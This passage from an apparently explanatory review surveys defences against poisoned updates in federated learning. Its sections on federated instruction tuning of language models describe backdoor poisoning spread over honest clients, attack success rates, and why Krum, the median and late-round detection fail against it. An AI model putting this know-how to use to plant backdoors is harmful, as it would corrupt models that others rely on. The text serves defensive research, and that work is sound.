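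FedGraph instead treats close agreement between updates as suspicious, as FoolsGold does. The server builds a graph linking any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It measures how many links each client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the other clients in the graph. It then clusters the clients on these measures and drops the outliers. FedGraph caught 92.5% to 100% of malicious updates and rejected at most 5% of honest ones.

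An attacker could respond by adding different noise to each malicious update, as FoolsGold's attackers did, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They measured ordinary quality by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Plain averaging scored above 250,000, which is worse than picking words at random. FedGraph's 353 is far better but still poor, so it's hard to tell how the defences affect a model that works properly.

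*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also reports that robust aggregation is often unstable on updates from large language models and proposes training a detector on the LoRA updates.

A harder problem arises when no client is malicious but an attacker has planted poisoned examples in the training text that organisations collect from users and public sources. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, spread such examples over ten honest clients that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The attack success rate was 93% to 99.5% when 10% of every client's data was poisoned, and above 70% when 2% was.

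Krum kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Above half, it failed, as did the other two defences that Zhao and colleagues tried. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose each client's update is its own honest part hᵢ plus the same backdoor shift s. Then

uᵢ − uⱼ = (hᵢ + s) − (hⱼ + s) = hᵢ − hⱼ

If poisoning adds the same shift s to every client's update, the shift cancels when two updates are subtracted, so the distances between clients don't change. The median doesn't remove the shift either, since adding s to every update adds s to the median. Removing outliers can't help because the remaining updates are also poisoned, and it discards useful data.

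Detection is also harder late in training. Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor component grows quickly in early rounds, peaks and then shrinks. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce little error, so the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. A server that starts checking late may find nothing, even if the model has a working backdoor.

A larger test by much the same team, in *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. It used 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and paired each of four question-answering datasets with each of four kinds of trigger. With Krum, the attack success rate was within five points of the undefended rate in 13 of the 16 combinations. Most attacks also worked against the median and the trimmed mean.

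Their remedy moves the check to the clients, who can see the examples. Each client computes a gradient for each of its training examples, converts the gradients to frequencies, and clusters the examples. It sends the centre of its largest cluster to the server, which combines the centres and returns a common reference. The client then discards the examples that don't cluster with this reference. This took about 13 seconds in total before training began and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations.

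The server still needs its own tests for malicious clients, which would skip the cleaning. The method also fails if most of the data on every client is poisoned.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, FoolsGold and FLAME all compare every client with every other, which takes on the order of n²d operations for n clients and d parameters. For a round with 1,000 clients and a model with 10 million parameters, that is on the order of 10¹³ operations.

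- There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.
- One squared distance takes 10 million subtractions, 10 million multiplications and about as many additions, or 30 million operations.
- All the distances together take about 15 trillion operations.

Computing the distances between every pair of updates takes about 15 trillion operations, or about 1.5 seconds on a data-centre processor that performs 10 trillion per second. Plain averaging takes about 10 billion operations, roughly 1,500 times fewer, and norm clipping takes a few times more than averaging.

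Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such tests take too much computation to use in production, where a round can have up to 5,000 clients. Judging by the arithmetic alone, that seems too strong. The work grows 25-fold, to about 375 trillion operations, but the same processor would still finish it in under 40 seconds, and a round on phones has to wait for the phones to train anyway. In BackFed's FEMNIST runs, with 30 clients and a small model, aggregation took 0.35 seconds with averaging, 0.44 with Krum and 0.58 with FoolsGold.

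Memory is a bigger obstacle. Storing 1,000 updates of 10 million parameters each takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and storing 5,000 would take 200 gigabytes. A server that averages or clips can add each update to a running total and delete it, but a server that runs a pairwise test must store all the updates at once.

A defence's loss of accuracy can be a bigger drawback than its added computation. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients and no attack, plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, while Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

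### When the server may see only the sum

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, so privacy-conscious systems may hide individual updates from the server. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. These vectors cancel when the server adds up the messages, so it learns the correct sum, but each message looks random on its own. The server therefore lacks the individual updates that every test in this family needs.

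One compromise is to split clients into groups and reveal only each group's sum, so the server compares sums much as it does in bucketing. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, point out that small groups reveal more about each member, while large ones make a poisoned update harder to detect among honest ones.

Another approach, which Sun and colleagues suggested, is for each client to prove that its hidden update is short. In *RoFL* (2021), the client sends a commitment to every parameter, a kind of sealed number that it can't change afterwards. For a parameter w and a random number r, the commitment is

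C = gʷ × hʳ

where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group in which it is impractical to recover the exponents. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the server can check the total without opening any of them. Each client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that every parameter lies within a permitted range and reveals nothing else.

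Limiting each parameter separately puts only a loose limit on the length of the whole update. If each of 10 million parameters may be as large as B, the update may be as long as √10,000,000 × B, or about 3,160 × B. Limiting the length directly takes considerably more computation and communication, because the client also has to commit to the square of every parameter and prove facts about the squares.

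*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview of such protocols, explains that the size of the proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, although the time to create and check them grows in proportion to that number. The commitments take more space. Each is usually 32 bytes or more, so 10 million of them need at least 320 megabytes per client per round, compared with 40 megabytes for the update itself, unless the system can commit to fewer numbers. The proofs and commitments provide only norm bounding, which does not check direction.

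ByzSecAgg runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and cuts it into K pieces.
2. It sends every other client a share, a scrambled combination of the pieces from which a limited number of colluding clients can learn nothing.
3. For every pair of updates, each client computes a product from the shares it holds and sends the result to the server.
4. The server combines the results to recover the true distance between each pair, runs Multi-Krum and announces which clients it has selected.
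5. The clients add up the selected clients' shares, and the server reconstructs the sum.

Commitments let clients check that nobody sends inconsistent shares. The server learns the sum and all pairwise distances. The distances show which clients' updates are similar, and so perhaps which clients hold similar data, but they don't reveal the updates themselves.

The work moves from the server to the clients. Suppose that, with the same 1,000 clients and 10 million parameters, up to 100 clients drop out, 100 are malicious and 100 collude to spy on others. K can then be at most 250. By Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues' formulas, each client sends about 82 million numbers instead of 10 million, while an earlier scheme, BREA, would need 10 billion. At a usual level of security, each of the 82 million numbers takes 32 bytes, so a client sends about 2.6 gigabytes per round. It also performs about 20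 billion multiplications to help the server measure distances. That load would be manageable for a hospital's data centre but not for a phone on a home connection.

The two-server version of FLAME requires less of clients but more trust. A client can split the number 3 into a random 17 and the remainder, −14, and send one part to each server. Neither part reveals the number on its own, and each server can add up the parts it receives without contacting the other. To multiply or compare hidden numbers, the servers have to exchange messages. FLAME does both in every round, which is why the private version is so much slower.

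FLAME's private version uses two servers and assumes that each follows the protocol but may try to learn about the clients' data. The servers must also belong to operators who won't share what they receive, since together they could reconstruct every client's model.

### What operators are known to use

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice, because it was efficient. They cited Gboard, Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank as examples. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they were well placed to know about Gboard. Practice may have changed since then.

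Of these defences, norm clipping is the most likely to be in use already, as part of differential privacy. An operator that wants differential privacy has to limit each client's influence before adding noise, and it usually does this by clipping the client's update. Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so each phone has to clip its own. This still limits an attacker who can only poison the phone's data. But an attacker who has altered the phone's software can skip the clipping, and the server won't notice unless it requires proof that each update is within the limit, as RoFL does.
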